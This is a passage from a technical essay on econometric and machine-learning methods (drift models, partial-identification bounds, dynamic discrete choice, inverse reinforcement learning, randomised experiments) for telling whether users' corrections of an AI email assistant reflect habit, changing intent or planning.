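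When Vloeberghs and colleagues simulated people whose previous response did affect the next one, the model recovered the true effect of 0.5 at every level of drift, including zero. A version of the model without drift overestimated the effect. The table shows how well the model recovered each person's parameters, measured as the correlation between true and estimated values across 50 simulated people.

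| What the model estimates for each person | 500 trials per person | 5,000 trials per person |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of the recorded inputs | above 0.98 | above 0.98 |
| How long drift lasts (ρ) | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Size of the drift (σ²) | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Long-run average (μ) | 0.63 | 0.90 |

The model treats the previous response as another recorded input, so 500 trials are enough to estimate its effect well. The least accurate estimate is the long-run average, which would be the most useful one for an assistant. If a user's mood takes dozens of drafts to return to normal, 500 drafts contain only a few separate moods, and their average can differ noticeably from her true long-run average. The model is better at tracking the mood itself. With 500 trials, the correlation between the estimated and true paths averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.96 across people.

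Vloeberghs and colleagues also fitted the model to real judgments from an earlier study by Shekhar and Rahnev, in which 20 people each completed 2,790 trials. The estimates of ρ ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. At these values, half of any departure from a person's average criterion disappears within about 3 to 17 trials. Gupta and Brody had simulated drift with a ρ of 0.9995, at which this takes almost 1,400 trials. A model that assumes the wrong speed follows the criterion less accurately. When Vloeberghs and colleagues simulated data based on the 20 people and fixed ρ at 0.9995, the estimated paths got worse for all 20.

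Drift this fast is a problem for treating changing intent as a slow background trend, because a mood that fades after three drafts is very hard to distinguish from a reaction to the last draft. However, for their 20 human participants, Vloeberghs and colleagues report only how much the criterion drifted, not how much each response affected the next. It is also unclear whether people's standards for emails drift as fast as their judgments in a repetitive laboratory task.

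The joint models also assume that a history effect lasts only one step. Suppose each correction adds a little to a user's urge to correct, and the urge fades by a fifth with every draft. γ then captures only the effect of the latest correction. Much of the rest will be counted as drift, which fades in a similar way. Gupta and Brody recommend including slower reactions explicitly when they are plausible. An analyst could do this by replacing c(t−1) with a running total in which older corrections count for less.

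Marketing researchers combine the same three elements in state-space models of brand choice. In one common form, a household's liking for a brand consists of an average across all households, which changes over time, and the household's own deviation from that average. Another term raises the appeal of the brand the household bought last. This form suits changes that affect many users at once, such as a new company style guide, better than it suits moods, which change at different times for different people. A model can include both a shared trend and individual drift, but then both have to be estimated from the data.

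### Bounds under weaker assumptions

Each joint model assumes a particular form of drift, and an analyst may have no good reason to choose one form over another. The analyst can instead assume less and accept a range for the history effect rather than a single number.

Torgovitsky (2019), in *Nonparametric Inference on State Dependence in Unemployment*, starts with no assumptions about drift. Applied to corrections, the approach considers two possible responses for each user and draft, the one she would give if she had corrected the previous draft and the one she would give if she had accepted it. The log contains only one of them. Torgovitsky asks what share of people would respond differently in the two cases.

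A user shows positive dependence if she would correct this draft had she corrected the previous one, but accept it had she accepted the previous one. This rules out anyone who corrected one draft and accepted the other. The remaining users gave the same response twice, and any number of them, from none to all, could have been reacting to their previous response. In each of populations A, B and C, 68% of users give the same response twice, so the share with positive dependence is between 0 and 68%.

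Torgovitsky proves that the lower limit on the effect of earlier responses is zero for any data. Without further assumptions, no record can rule out that earlier responses explain all the persistence, either.

His main additional assumption is stationarity, which means that the two imagined responses, and short sequences of them, have the same distribution across the population at every step. Individual moods can come and go, as in population C, as long as about as many people become fussier as become more easygoing. The assumption rules out everyone becoming fussier at once.

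Stationarity helps only when the correction rate changes. If dispositions are stable, any change in the rate must come from people's reactions to their own earlier responses. In Population B, if the record starts after users have settled down, they correct half of all drafts at every step, and the lower limit stays at zero however long the record is. If it starts with their first draft, when they have no earlier correction to react to, they correct 32% of first drafts, 44% of second drafts and eventually 50%. The rise after the second draft implies that the previous response matters for at least 6% of users. The true figure is at least 36%, but the 6% limit does exclude zero. The conclusion fails if new users also become fussier as they get used to the assistant, because their dispositions are then not stable.

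To find the limits, Torgovitsky lists every possible combination of imagined responses, then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to identify which populations that fit the data have the smallest and largest history effects. With seven recorded periods, there are 8,192 combinations.

He applied this to 3,435 American men with a high-school education, using seven interviews four months apart. Under the stationarity assumption, past unemployment accounted for at least 34% to 41% of the men's tendency to remain unemployed from one interview to the next, depending on the length of the sequences assumed to be stationary. The 95% confidence intervals start at 11% and 15%, although Torgovitsky's simulations suggest these intervals are wider than necessary. The lower limits remained substantial when he let the probability of each sequence change by 15% or more between periods.

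Torgovitsky also tested a stronger assumption, that all lasting differences between the men were permanent and everything else was chance, independent from one interview to the next. Conditional logit makes the same assumption about all unmeasured factors. The data overwhelmingly rejected it. An analyst who plans to use conditional logit on corrections could run the same test first.

Khan, Ponomareva and Tamer (2021), in *Identification of Dynamic Binary Response Models*, use stationarity to bound gamma itself. They keep the working model's additive structure but allow the remaining influences on a user's response to follow any distribution and persist from one step to the next, as long as that distribution does not change over time.

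For example, suppose that, among users who received the same sequence of draft lengths, 50% accepted both of the first two drafts. The third draft was 100 words shorter than the second, so users should have liked it better, yet only 45% accepted it. Since the users' dispositions haven't changed and the third draft is better, earlier corrections must have made some users more likely to correct. Gamma must be at least as large as the effect of 100 extra words.

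The answer is measured in words rather than log-odds because, without an assumed distribution, the data determine only the relative sizes of the effects. Words may be more useful to a designer anyway. Khan and colleagues prove that if at least one feature varies without limit, three recorded responses are enough to determine gamma relative to the other effects when gamma isn't negative, and four are enough whatever its sign. Real draft lengths vary within limits, so in practice the analyst gets a range for gamma. The features can include a shared time trend to represent a change that affects everyone at once.

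If all the drafts are the same, we can determine at most the sign of gamma, and often not even that. One of Khan and colleagues' conditions for a positive gamma is that the share of users who corrected both of the first two drafts and the share who accepted both of the next two add up to at least 100%. In populations A, B and C, they add up to 68%.

*Identification of Dynamic Panel Binary Response Models* (Khan, Ponomareva and Tamer, 2019), an earlier version of the work, ranks the assumptions analysts make about the unmeasured influences. Stationarity is the weakest, followed by exchangeability and then independence. The table also includes stationarity among users with the same first response, a common assumption from the 2021 version.

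| Assumption about the unmeasured influences | Does population C satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Their distribution is the same at every step (stationarity) | Yes |
| Their distribution is the same at every step among users who gave the same first response | No, because users who corrected the first draft start out fussier than average and then return to normal |
| Any order of the same influences is equally likely (exchangeability) | No, because moods at neighbouring steps are more alike than moods far apart |
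| Each step brings a fresh, unrelated influence (independence) | No |

Stronger assumptions narrow the range for gamma, but only the weakest assumption allows for the moods in C. If adding a stronger assumption makes the range much narrower, much of the apparent precision comes from ruling out drift.

### How long real records are

The methods differ greatly in how much data they need from each person.

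| Method | Data per person | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Lagged-input test | 2 consecutive drafts | About 770 in the example with a very large effect, 28,000 with a modest one |
| Khan and colleagues' bounds | 3 or 4 responses, including the first | Many, with varied drafts |
| Torgovitsky's bounds | 7 responses in the unemployment data | 3,435 |
| Hierarchical model of Vloeberghs and colleagues | 500 or more trials | 50 in most simulations, 20 in the human data |
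| Gupta and Brody's model | 1,000 to 50,000 trials | Each rat analysed separately |

Most records of corrections are too short for the last two. The robot-arm study by Wang, Wang and colleagues had 64 attempts per person, and most of the chats that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand ended before a fourth user message. Someone who has an assistant draft five emails every working day would take 20 weeks to reach 500 emails and about 40 years to reach 50,000.

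Over a record as long as 20 weeks, the assistant will probably change several times, so the model has to include the assistant's version as a task feature. The steps will also be unevenly spaced in time. If moods fade with time rather than with the number of drafts, the analyst should raise ρ to the power of the hours elapsed, so that a mood from before the weekend counts for little on Monday.

For group-level estimates such as the average history effect, Vloeberghs and colleagues recommend recruiting more people rather than collecting more trials from each. That suits a service with thousands of users, but the researchers didn't test the model with fewer than 500 trials per person. Before applying it to users with only 30 drafts each, an analyst should simulate users with that many drafts, a known gamma and plausible drift, and check whether the model recovers the gamma. Some of the simulated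 users should have moods that switch suddenly, as in population C, because the model assumes gradual change.

The lagged-input test and the bounds are more realistic when records are short. Both work best when drafts vary for reasons unrelated to the user, but an assistant that adapts well removes much of that variation. Existing logs may therefore provide the clearest evidence about history effects on days when the assistant performed unusually badly.

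## Modelling people who plan ahead when they correct

The methods so far explain a correction by the draft in front of the user, her earlier responses and her mood, but not by what she hopes to gain later. Telling an assistant why it should stop opening emails with a joke takes longer than deleting the joke, and the extra effort is worthwhile only if more emails are coming. A user who considers this will correct less as a project nears its end, even though her taste in emails hasn't changed.

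### A planner who seems to lose interest

Suppose an assistant makes the same mistake in every draft for a project. The user loses 1 unit of utility for each draft in which she leaves the mistake, and 2 for each draft in which she corrects it, because she has to explain what is wrong. A correction removes the mistake from the current draft and has a 0.5 chance of preventing it permanently. The user knows how many drafts remain and wants to minimise her expected total loss.

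Her best plan comes from working backwards. On the last draft, tolerating the mistake costs 1 and correcting it costs 2, so she tolerates it. With two drafts left, tolerating costs 1 now and 1 later, while correcting costs 2 now plus half of the last draft's cost, or 2.5 in total. In general, if W is the expected cost of all later drafts when the mistake persists:

cost of tolerating = 1 + W

cost of correcting = 2 + 0.5·W

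Correcting is therefore better when W is above 2.

| Drafts left, including this one | Expected cost of tolerating | Expected cost of correcting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Tolerate |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | Tolerate |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | Correct |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.75 | Correct |
| 10 | 4.98 | 3.99 | Correct |

If the project has ten drafts and no correction ever takes effect, she corrects the first seven, is indifferent about correcting the eighth, and accepts the last two. Throughout the project, the mistake bothers her half as much as the effort of correcting it. An analyst who ignores planning would conclude that it bothered her more than the effort at first and less by the end. Her log looks the same as that of a user who stopped caring about the mistake. The two could be told apart if the client ordered ten more drafts, because only the planner would start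 correcting again.

When she gives up depends on how well she thinks the assistant learns. If she believes a correction has probability p of preventing the mistake for good, she corrects as long as more than 1 + 1/p drafts remain. At p = 0.25, she is indifferent with five drafts left, and if she thinks the assistant never learns, she never corrects. So a user whose corrections keep failing may lower her estimate of p and give up sooner. This is a history effect because earlier corrections changed her beliefs, though her values stayed fixed.

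### From a plan to probabilities

Real users don't switch from always correcting to never correcting at an exact point. Dynamic discrete choice models allow for this. They describe a person who chooses repeatedly among a few options, weighs later consequences, and is also subject to passing influences, such as being in a hurry, that she notices and the analyst doesn't. Econometricians call these influences shocks. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey these models, which Rust helped to found in 1987 with a study of when to replace bus engines. The standard version consists of three equations:

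Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ·E[V(s′)]

V(s) = τ·log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

Here s is the situation (whether the mistake persists and how many drafts are left), a is an option, and r is its immediate payoff, or reward. Q is the option's long-run value, which is r plus δ times the average value V of the situations s′ that may follow. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to the next step, and τ is the size of the shocks. The first two equations form the soft Bellman equation, called "soft" because shocks sometimes make the usually worse option better. As τ shrinks to zero, the person follows the exact plan in the table.

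The third equation is a logit in which the log-odds of correcting equal the difference between the long-run values of correcting and tolerating, divided by τ. With δ = 1 and τ = 0.25, the planner behaves as follows while the mistake persists.

| Drafts left | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of correcting | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

This pattern biases conditional logit. Among users whose mistake never went away, corrections in the last four drafts cluster near the start of those four, and the method estimates gamma at 1.89. The true value is zero, because with a given number of drafts remaining, a user who still faces the mistake is equally likely to correct it whether or not she corrected it in the previous draft.

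### Estimating the costs

Rust's method, called the nested fixed point, searches for the payoffs that make the log most probable:

1. Guess the costs of tolerating and correcting.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation for those costs, which gives the probability of each choice.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded choices are.
4. Adjust the guess and repeat until the probability stops rising.

When there is no last draft to work back from, V appears on both sides of the equation, so the method has to find a fixed point again for every guess. With the usual algorithm, the computation in each round grows with the cube of the number of situations, which makes the method slow when the situation includes everything the assistant has learned.

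Hotz and Miller avoided most of this work in 1993 with a two-step method. The analyst first estimates the choice probabilities directly from the log, then uses them to calculate long-run values. This works because the equations imply V(s) = Q(s, a) − τ·log P(a | s), so the analyst can tell from the frequency of a choice how its value compares with the value of the situation.

In the example, users correct the last draft 1.8% of the time, a log-odds of −4, so correcting costs 4 more than tolerating, in units of τ. With two drafts left, they correct 11.8% of the time, a log-odds of −2.01. The increase of 1.99 is the value of a 50% chance of avoiding the last mistake, so facing that mistake costs 3.98. This is slightly less than the cost of always tolerating it, which is 4, because users occasionally correct it. Tolerating therefore costs 4 units and correcting costs 8, which matches the true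 ratio of 1 to 2.

The two-step method is less precise when few users have faced a situation, because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over to the costs. Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed using the estimated costs to recalculate the probabilities, then estimating the costs again. If the estimates stop changing as these steps are repeated, they match those found by maximising the likelihood of the choices directly.

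For both methods, the analyst needs to know what the user expects to happen. If the analyst wrongly assumes that she expects every correction to work, the same two probabilities imply a penalty of 2 units for tolerating the mistake and 6 for correcting it. This model predicts corrections 47% of the time with three drafts left and 78% with four left, when the true rates are 48% and 83%. Detecting such small differences takes a lot of data, even though the estimated penalty for tolerating the mistake is half its true value.

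Analysts usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of professional tennis that inferred servers' beliefs about where to serve instead of assuming them. The researchers treated the payoffs as known because a server aims to win the game. For corrections, an analyst rarely knows either the payoffs or the beliefs.

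### The same model in machine learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour. In Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy version, the analyst lists features that may matter to the person, such as the number of tolerated mistakes and the number of corrections. Many patterns of behaviour would produce the same average totals for these features as the log. The method picks the pattern with the highest entropy, meaning the one whose choices are as random as the totals allow.

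Rawat and Rust show that the result obeys the same soft Bellman equation and logit formula as dynamic discrete choice. It is also the maximum-likelihood solution, because the likelihood peaks exactly when the model's feature totals match those in the log. Economists attribute the randomness to shocks that the person sees, while machine learning researchers treat it as part of the person's strategy, but both interpretations predict the same choices.

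Machine learning researchers have applied the approach on a much larger scale. One Google Maps model with 360 million parameters learned route preferences from 110 million trips. But more data doesn't remove the limits on what can be inferred from people's choices.

### Many rewards fit equally well

Choice probabilities depend only on differences between the options' long-run values. If every option in a situation became 10 points better, the choice probabilities would stay the same. We can therefore estimate from a log how much better correcting is than tolerating, but not how good either one is.

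This leaves a whole family of rewards that explain the log equally well. Take any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and define a new reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − h(s) + δ·E[h(s′)]

To see that choices don't change:

1. Suppose the new value of each situation is V′(s) = V(s) − h(s).
2. The new long-run value of an option is then Q′(s, a) = r′(s, a) + δ·E[V(s′) − h(s′)]. The terms with h(s′) cancel, which leaves Q(s, a) − h(s).
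3. Every option in the situation has lost the same amount, h(s), so the choice probabilities are the same. The value of the situation has also fallen by h(s), as step 1 supposed.

Conversely, if two rewards produce the same probabilities, their long-run values can differ only by an amount common to all options in a situation. Calling that amount h(s) and reversing the steps gives the formula above. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that one member of the family is the logarithm of the choice probability (multiplied by τ here). With that reward, every situation has a value of zero, so planning ahead would not change the choices.

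A user who plans ahead and has fixed preferences produces exactly the same record of corrections as a user who never thinks ahead and becomes less willing to correct as the project goes on. The second user's intent changes, but we cannot tell the two users apart from any number of such records without an additional assumption.

### Choosing one reward

An analyst can select one reward by assuming that it has a simple form. To recover the costs of 4 and 8 units, the analyst assumed that they were the same at every draft. That assumption rules out a taste that fades, so the result isn't evidence that the user's taste was stable.

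The other common approach is to assume the payoff of one option in every situation, known as the anchor. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards even when the model fits the choices perfectly. For example, an analyst might assume that tolerating a mistake has a payoff of 0 when its true payoff is −1. With n drafts left, the function that sets the payoff from tolerating to 0 is h = −n, and the payoff from correcting becomes 0.5·n − 1.5, so the user appears to enjoy correcting early drafts and dislike correcting late ones.

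The table compares three rewards that predict the same choices with the current assistant. The last column shows the choices each reward predicts if an update leaves the assistant unable to learn from corrections.

| Reward | Payoff from correcting instead of tolerating, 10 drafts left | 4 left | 1 left | Predicted chance of correcting with 10 left after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.02 |
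| Log of the choice probability | 0.98 | 0.40 | −1 | 0.98 |
| Wrong anchor (tolerating is free) | 3.5 | 0.5 | −1 | Almost 1 |

A designer who relied on either of the wrong rewards would expect users to keep correcting an assistant that no longer listens.

Some questions have the same answer for every reward in the family. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log-probability reward gives the correct difference in value between two strategies, as long as the environment stays the same. With two drafts left, for example, always correcting has an expected total reward of −3 and never correcting has −2. Under the log-probability reward, the totals are −1.04 and −0.04, so the difference is still 1. A learner therefore doesn't need to know the true reward if it only has to compare strategies for use with the present assistant.

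Some studies do have a credible anchor. Rawat and Rust describe one in which readers of serialised fiction could stop at any point. Someone who has quit a series gets nothing more from it, so the researchers could reasonably set the payoff from quitting to zero. That would be harder to justify for an email assistant, because a user who abandons it still has to write her emails.

Another method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, is designed to learn the immediate reward separately from the h terms. In one test, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A reward learned with this method let the robot find a new crawling gait, while a robot trained by a related imitation method failed completely. But the method is guaranteed to find the true reward only if the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends only on the situation. Corrections break both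 conditions, because they don't always take effect and making them requires effort.

The same choice of zero point arises in learning from human feedback. Li, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that the choices come from a person who follows a dynamic discrete choice model. Their method has three stages:

1. Estimate the choice probabilities and long-run values from the person's choices.
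2. Subtract the discounted value of the next situation from each option's long-run value to recover its immediate reward.
3. Find a good strategy for the learner, with a penalty for actions whose rewards are uncertain because the data contain few examples.

The penalty lets them prove that the learner comes close to the best strategy even when the data cover only the situations that strategy leads to. To make the values unique, they assume that one option has a long-run value of zero in every situation. For the planner, setting the value of tolerating to zero would make the mistake appear to lower the reward by nearly 1 with ten drafts left and by nothing on the last one. This can affect what the learner does, because rewards in the same family rank strategies identically only when the learner discounts the future as the person does, and this learner doesn't discount at all.

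Watching the same people in different conditions provides information that no single log can. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to determine rewards up to a constant, provided that the consequences of actions differ enough between the two. Observing the planner with one assistant that learns from half of all corrections and another that never learns would distinguish the three rewards in the table.

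### Personal constants inside a plan

In the working model, a user's constant adds the same amount to her log-odds at every step, so conditional logit can cancel it. Planning complicates this because a user who finds mistakes unusually irritating also gains more from preventing them, by an amount that depends on the situation. Her constant therefore affects both today's payoff and the value of future ones.

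Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, worked out when the constant still cancels. Suppose a user's payoff depends on her previous response but on nothing earlier, and there is no final draft. Her future payoffs then depend on her current response but not on her previous one. Their value adds the same amount to her log-odds at every step, so it becomes part of her constant and cancels with it. Comparing 0011 with 0101 still gives the right gamma, whether or not users plan ahead, and even if some look further ahead than others. This result doesn't hold for the ten-draft project, because preventing a mistake is worth less with every draft.

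The result also fails when the length of a run matters, for example if each correction in a row makes the user more irritated and more likely to correct again. The odds of the sequence 010111 against 011011 equal the odds of correcting after two corrections in a row, divided by the odds of correcting after just one. If users don't plan, the logarithm of this ratio is the effect of the longer run. If they do, it also includes the change in how they value the future, which differs between users by an unknown amount.

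Aguirregabiria and colleagues prove that their method can't recover any of the run-length effects when users plan ahead. If users don't plan ahead and there are n responses after the first, it recovers the effect of every run length up to n − 2.

The one exception is when irritation stops growing after a certain number of corrections in a row. Beyond that point, extending the run no longer changes the future, so the analyst can recover the last increase in irritation, though not the earlier ones. Recovering it takes five responses after the first if irritation levels off after two corrections, and eleven if it levels off after five.

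Most applied studies avoid the problem by using random effects, with the assumption that people belong to a small number of hidden types.

### How far ahead people look

Researchers often fix the discount factor in advance because choices usually don't reveal it. Schiraldi and Levy (2020), in *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that choices can reveal it under some forms of history dependence. They prove that, under their other assumptions, this requires at least the last two choices to affect a person's payoffs or options. If only the latest choice matters, a planner is indistinguishable from someone who ignores the future.

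Suppose an assistant offers a "make this a rule" button only to users who corrected both of the last two drafts. Two users without the button see the same draft today. One corrected yesterday's draft and the other accepted it. If the first user corrects today's draft, she will get the button tomorrow, but the second user won't get it even if he corrects. Someone who ignores the future would respond to today's draft the same way in either position, while a planner has an extra reason to correct it if she also corrected yesterday's. This raises her log-odds of correcting by the discount factor multiplied by the value of having the button tomorrow. The analyst can estimate that value from the choices users make with and without the button.

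This kind of variation also solves the anchor problem. When past choices affect only which options are available, Schiraldi and Levy can recover the payoffs, apart from a single constant. The button needs to be missing only occasionally, as long as past choices affect how often it is missing.

However, an ordinary history effect would produce the same pattern as planning for the button, since users who corrected yesterday would also correct more today. The button example works only if yesterday's correction doesn't change today's taste. Schiraldi and Levy extend their result to tastes that depend on the past, including habits and addiction, but the analyst must then know the size of at least one such effect in advance, for example that it is zero. Even then, the analyst can use choices to work out the discount factor but not the payoffs, because each additional history adds as many unknowns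 as equations. A comparison like this can't measure both planning and gamma.

People may also give extra weight to the present. A user who gives everything after the current draft 60% of its usual weight would tolerate the planner's mistake with four drafts left, even though it is still worth correcting. An analyst could easily take this for a lower opinion of the assistant's ability to learn. To separate this bias from ordinary discounting, Schiraldi and Levy rely on a memory of three choices, at least four options and a way for people to commit in advance, such as scheduling a rule to take effect two drafts from now.

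### Goals that switch

Some researchers explain changes in behaviour as switches between a few fixed goals. A user might try to get every draft right at first but, after a frustrating afternoon, just want to get the emails sent. Each goal has its own reward, and the analyst must infer both the rewards and when each goal was active.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, compare several ways of modelling how goals change. An earlier method, HIQL, assumes that the next goal depends only on the present one. SWIRL (Ke et al., 2025) also lets switching depend on the situation and lets rewards depend on recent history. To account for history, it treats each recent sequence of situations as a separate situation. This quickly becomes impractical, because remembering two steps in a maze with 127 positions requires 16,129 situations.

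PRISM, the model that Sheng and colleagues propose, uses a small recurrent neural network instead, which keeps a running summary of everything so far. The analyst chooses the number of goals, and the method repeats three steps:

1. For each recorded action, calculate how likely each goal is to have been active. This combines the network's prediction with how well the goal explains the action.
2. Train the network to predict these probabilities from the history.
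3. Re-estimate each goal's reward, giving more weight to actions that probably came from that goal.

In one test, a simulated traveller on a five-by-five grid headed for a target but became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier. A hidden counter recorded the barriers, and at each one the chance of switching goals was 15% times the count, up to 90%. PRISM predicted held-out moves better than the other methods, with HIQL close behind. PRISM also came closest to the true values for the goal of giving up, with an average error of 5.60 compared with 6.12 for HIQL. But a method that assumed a single goal throughout was more accurate about the original goal, with an error of 2.06 compared with PRISM's 2.40.

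Sheng and colleagues also studied ten thirsty mice in a dark maze. PRISM found three goals, which they interpreted as seeking water, returning home and exploring. Its log-likelihood on new data was −0.65, and SWIRL's was −0.73. If these are averages per move, PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52%, and SWIRL gave it 48%. In recordings of people operating a robot arm, a version with four goals separated approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. The fit kept improving up to six goals, the largest number they tried, so it didn't indicate how many goals the operators had.

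When a model that switches goals in response to history is applied to corrections, its network learns whatever predicts the next goal, whether or not it causes the switch. The model is therefore not a direct test for history effects. In population C, for example, past corrections predict the user's current mood well but don't influence it. A network trained on those records would make its predicted goal depend on past corrections, and an analyst could mistake this for the user reacting to them.

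Planning can also look like a switch between goals. If the record doesn't include the number of drafts left, a two-goal model would describe the planner as someone who first wanted to fix the mistake and then wanted to finish. PRISM calculates the value of an action under one goal as if that goal will last forever, so it can't represent a user who corrects early because she knows she will run out of patience later.

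### Fixed preferences over whole histories

In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should explain behaviour without assuming that tastes change. Someone who comes to enjoy music more as she hears more of it may have had the same preferences all along, including a preference for music that grows with experience. Taken to its limit, this argument lets us redescribe any change of preference as a fixed preference over whole histories. For example, the user who has become fussy would be described as having always preferred short emails after a week like this one.

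Choices with some randomness can always be redescribed using a fixed reward. If the situation is defined as the complete history of drafts and responses, the reward for each response can be the logarithm of its probability after that history. This log-probability reward never changes, and it reproduces the record exactly.

It works for all three populations. In population C, the fixed reward makes correcting more attractive than accepting by 0.88 (with τ = 1) after two corrections, and by 0.50 after an acceptance and then a correction. For population A, the figures are 1.18 and 0, and for B they are 0.75 in both cases. This description leaves out the moods in C and the lasting differences between users in A, and gives everyone in a population the same unchanging preferences over histories.

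If preferences may depend on the whole past, a record of choices can never refute the claim that they are fixed. Whether a user's preferences have changed therefore depends partly on how we describe them. A learner's report of "no change in preferences" is uninformative to its designer unless it specifies what those preferences may depend on.

The redescription fits the records of all three populations but makes the wrong prediction for two of them. If a user's fixed preference depends on her past responses, accepting an excellent draft instead of correcting it should make her less likely to correct the next one. That happens in population B but not in A or C.

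A fixed preference over histories could also predict correctly in population C if those histories were extended to include the deadline that put the user in a fussy mood. The analyst would still have to determine whether the preference depends on past corrections, which would be a history effect, or on past deadlines, which would be changing intent.

The unrestricted version is also of little use for prediction. With ten drafts and two possible responses to each, it needs 1,023 numbers, one for every history that can precede a response. The working model without drift needs two per user. The extra numbers don't help predict how a user will respond to an eleventh draft or to a new kind of email.

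Stigler and Becker's idea becomes more informative, and open to refutation, when it includes planning. If correcting drafts makes a user fussier and she knows it, she should take that into account before she starts. If she learns today that the assistant will stop accepting corrections next week, she should respond now, before anything about her drafts or her past has changed. A user whose fussiness grows with each correction but who doesn't plan ahead would carry on as before until the change arrives.

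## Experiments that separate the explanations

Habit, drift and planning can all produce the same log of corrections, but they predict different responses to a change the assistant's developer makes at random. The developer can therefore tell them apart with a few hundred well-chosen drafts, even though a much larger log wouldn't be enough.

### A planted fault

Suppose users correct half of the drafts they receive. The service randomly selects half of the users and adds a minor fault, such as a repeated greeting, to one draft for each of them. The fault raises the chance that they correct that draft from 0.5 to 0.9. Everyone then gets an ordinary draft, and the developer compares how often the two groups correct it.

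In population B, the group that saw the fault corrects the ordinary draft with probability 0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.644, compared with 0.50 for the other group. In A and C, the probability is 0.50 in both groups, because the fault doesn't change anyone's tastes or moods and random assignment gives both groups the same mix of users.

To find the size of the effect, the developer divides the difference at the second draft (0.144) by the difference at the first (0.4). The result, 0.36, matches the true difference between 0.68 and 0.32. This is the same as the lagged-input test, except that the developer created the variation.

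About 180 users per group give an 80% chance of detecting an effect this large. If one correction raised the chance of the next by only six percentage points, the experiment would need about 6,800 per group, so finding no difference in a small experiment is weak evidence against an effect. Even if two groups of 180 users had identical correction rates at the second draft, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about −26 to 26 percentage points.

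The division measures the effect on users who corrected the faulty draft but would have accepted a clean one. It assumes that no user would correct the clean draft but not the faulty one. A user violates this assumption if she would have trimmed the clean draft but abandons the faulty one and writes her own email.

As in the lagged-input test, the developer must compare everyone who got the fault with everyone who didn't, whether or not they fixed it. Otherwise, even population A can show a false history effect. For example, if the frequent correctors there fix 98% of faulty drafts and the others fix 82%, users who fixed the fault correct the next draft 53% of the time, compared with 26% for users who left it.

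Political scientists have used the same design to study whether voting is a habit. In *Voting May Be Habit-Forming*, Gerber, Green and Shachar (2003) ran an experiment with 25,200 registered voters and urged a random selection of them to vote in 1998. According to J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, 63.3% of the people who voted because of this encouragement voted again the following year, compared with 16.6% of equivalent people who hadn't voted in 1998.

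Later estimates are much smaller. In a 2006 experiment, a letter that showed people their own voting records raised turnout from 31% to 36%. Four years later, turnout among people who had received the letter was still 0.8 percentage points higher. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Experiments and eligibility cutoffs show that voting is habit forming*, divide this 0.8-point difference by the original 5-point increase to estimate that voting in 2006 raised turnout four years later by 16 percentage points. Their average estimate across many elections is about 10 points.

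Coppock and Green (2016) suggest in *Is Voting Habit Forming?* that people get used to voting in particular types of election. Similarly, someone who has just fixed a greeting may look more closely at the next greeting but not at the facts, so the developer should record what users correct as well as whether they make a correction.

Coppock and Green also warn against following up only the experiments that showed a large first effect. In some small experiments, chance puts more of the regular voters in the group that gets the letter. Those experiments show a large effect at the first election and another at the next, even if voting once doesn't make people more likely to vote again. A developer who tries twenty faults on small groups and follows up only those with the largest first effects would make the same mistake.

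When a service can't randomise, a cutoff date may work almost as well. Floridians who turned 18 just in time for the 2008 election cast about 250 votes per birth date, and those born slightly too late cast none. In 2012, when both groups could vote, the slightly older group cast about 25 more votes per birth date, so the estimated effect of voting in 2008 on voting in 2012 is 25/250, or 10 percentage points. Similarly, a service could first give an edit button only to accounts opened before 1 March. Once everyone has the button, it could compare accounts opened just before and just after that date, provided nothing else about them differs.

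### When the fault itself changes behaviour

The division is valid only under the exclusion condition, which requires that the fault affect the next response solely by causing a correction. The condition fails if the fault annoys users or makes them trust the assistant less, whether or not they correct the fault.

Even a small violation can produce a large false history effect. Suppose that in population A, seeing the fault makes users more suspicious and raises their next correction rate from 0.50 to 0.54. Dividing this 0.04 increase by the 0.4 increase in the first correction rate gives a history effect of 0.10 where none exists. If the fault had raised the first correction rate by only 0.05, the false effect would be 0.80. A more obvious fault reduces this error but is also more likely to annoy people.

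*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors can change users' behaviour even when nobody corrects them. In the experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, with the number of failures set at random. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams didn't reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones, so choosing an understandable error may not prevent a loss of trust.

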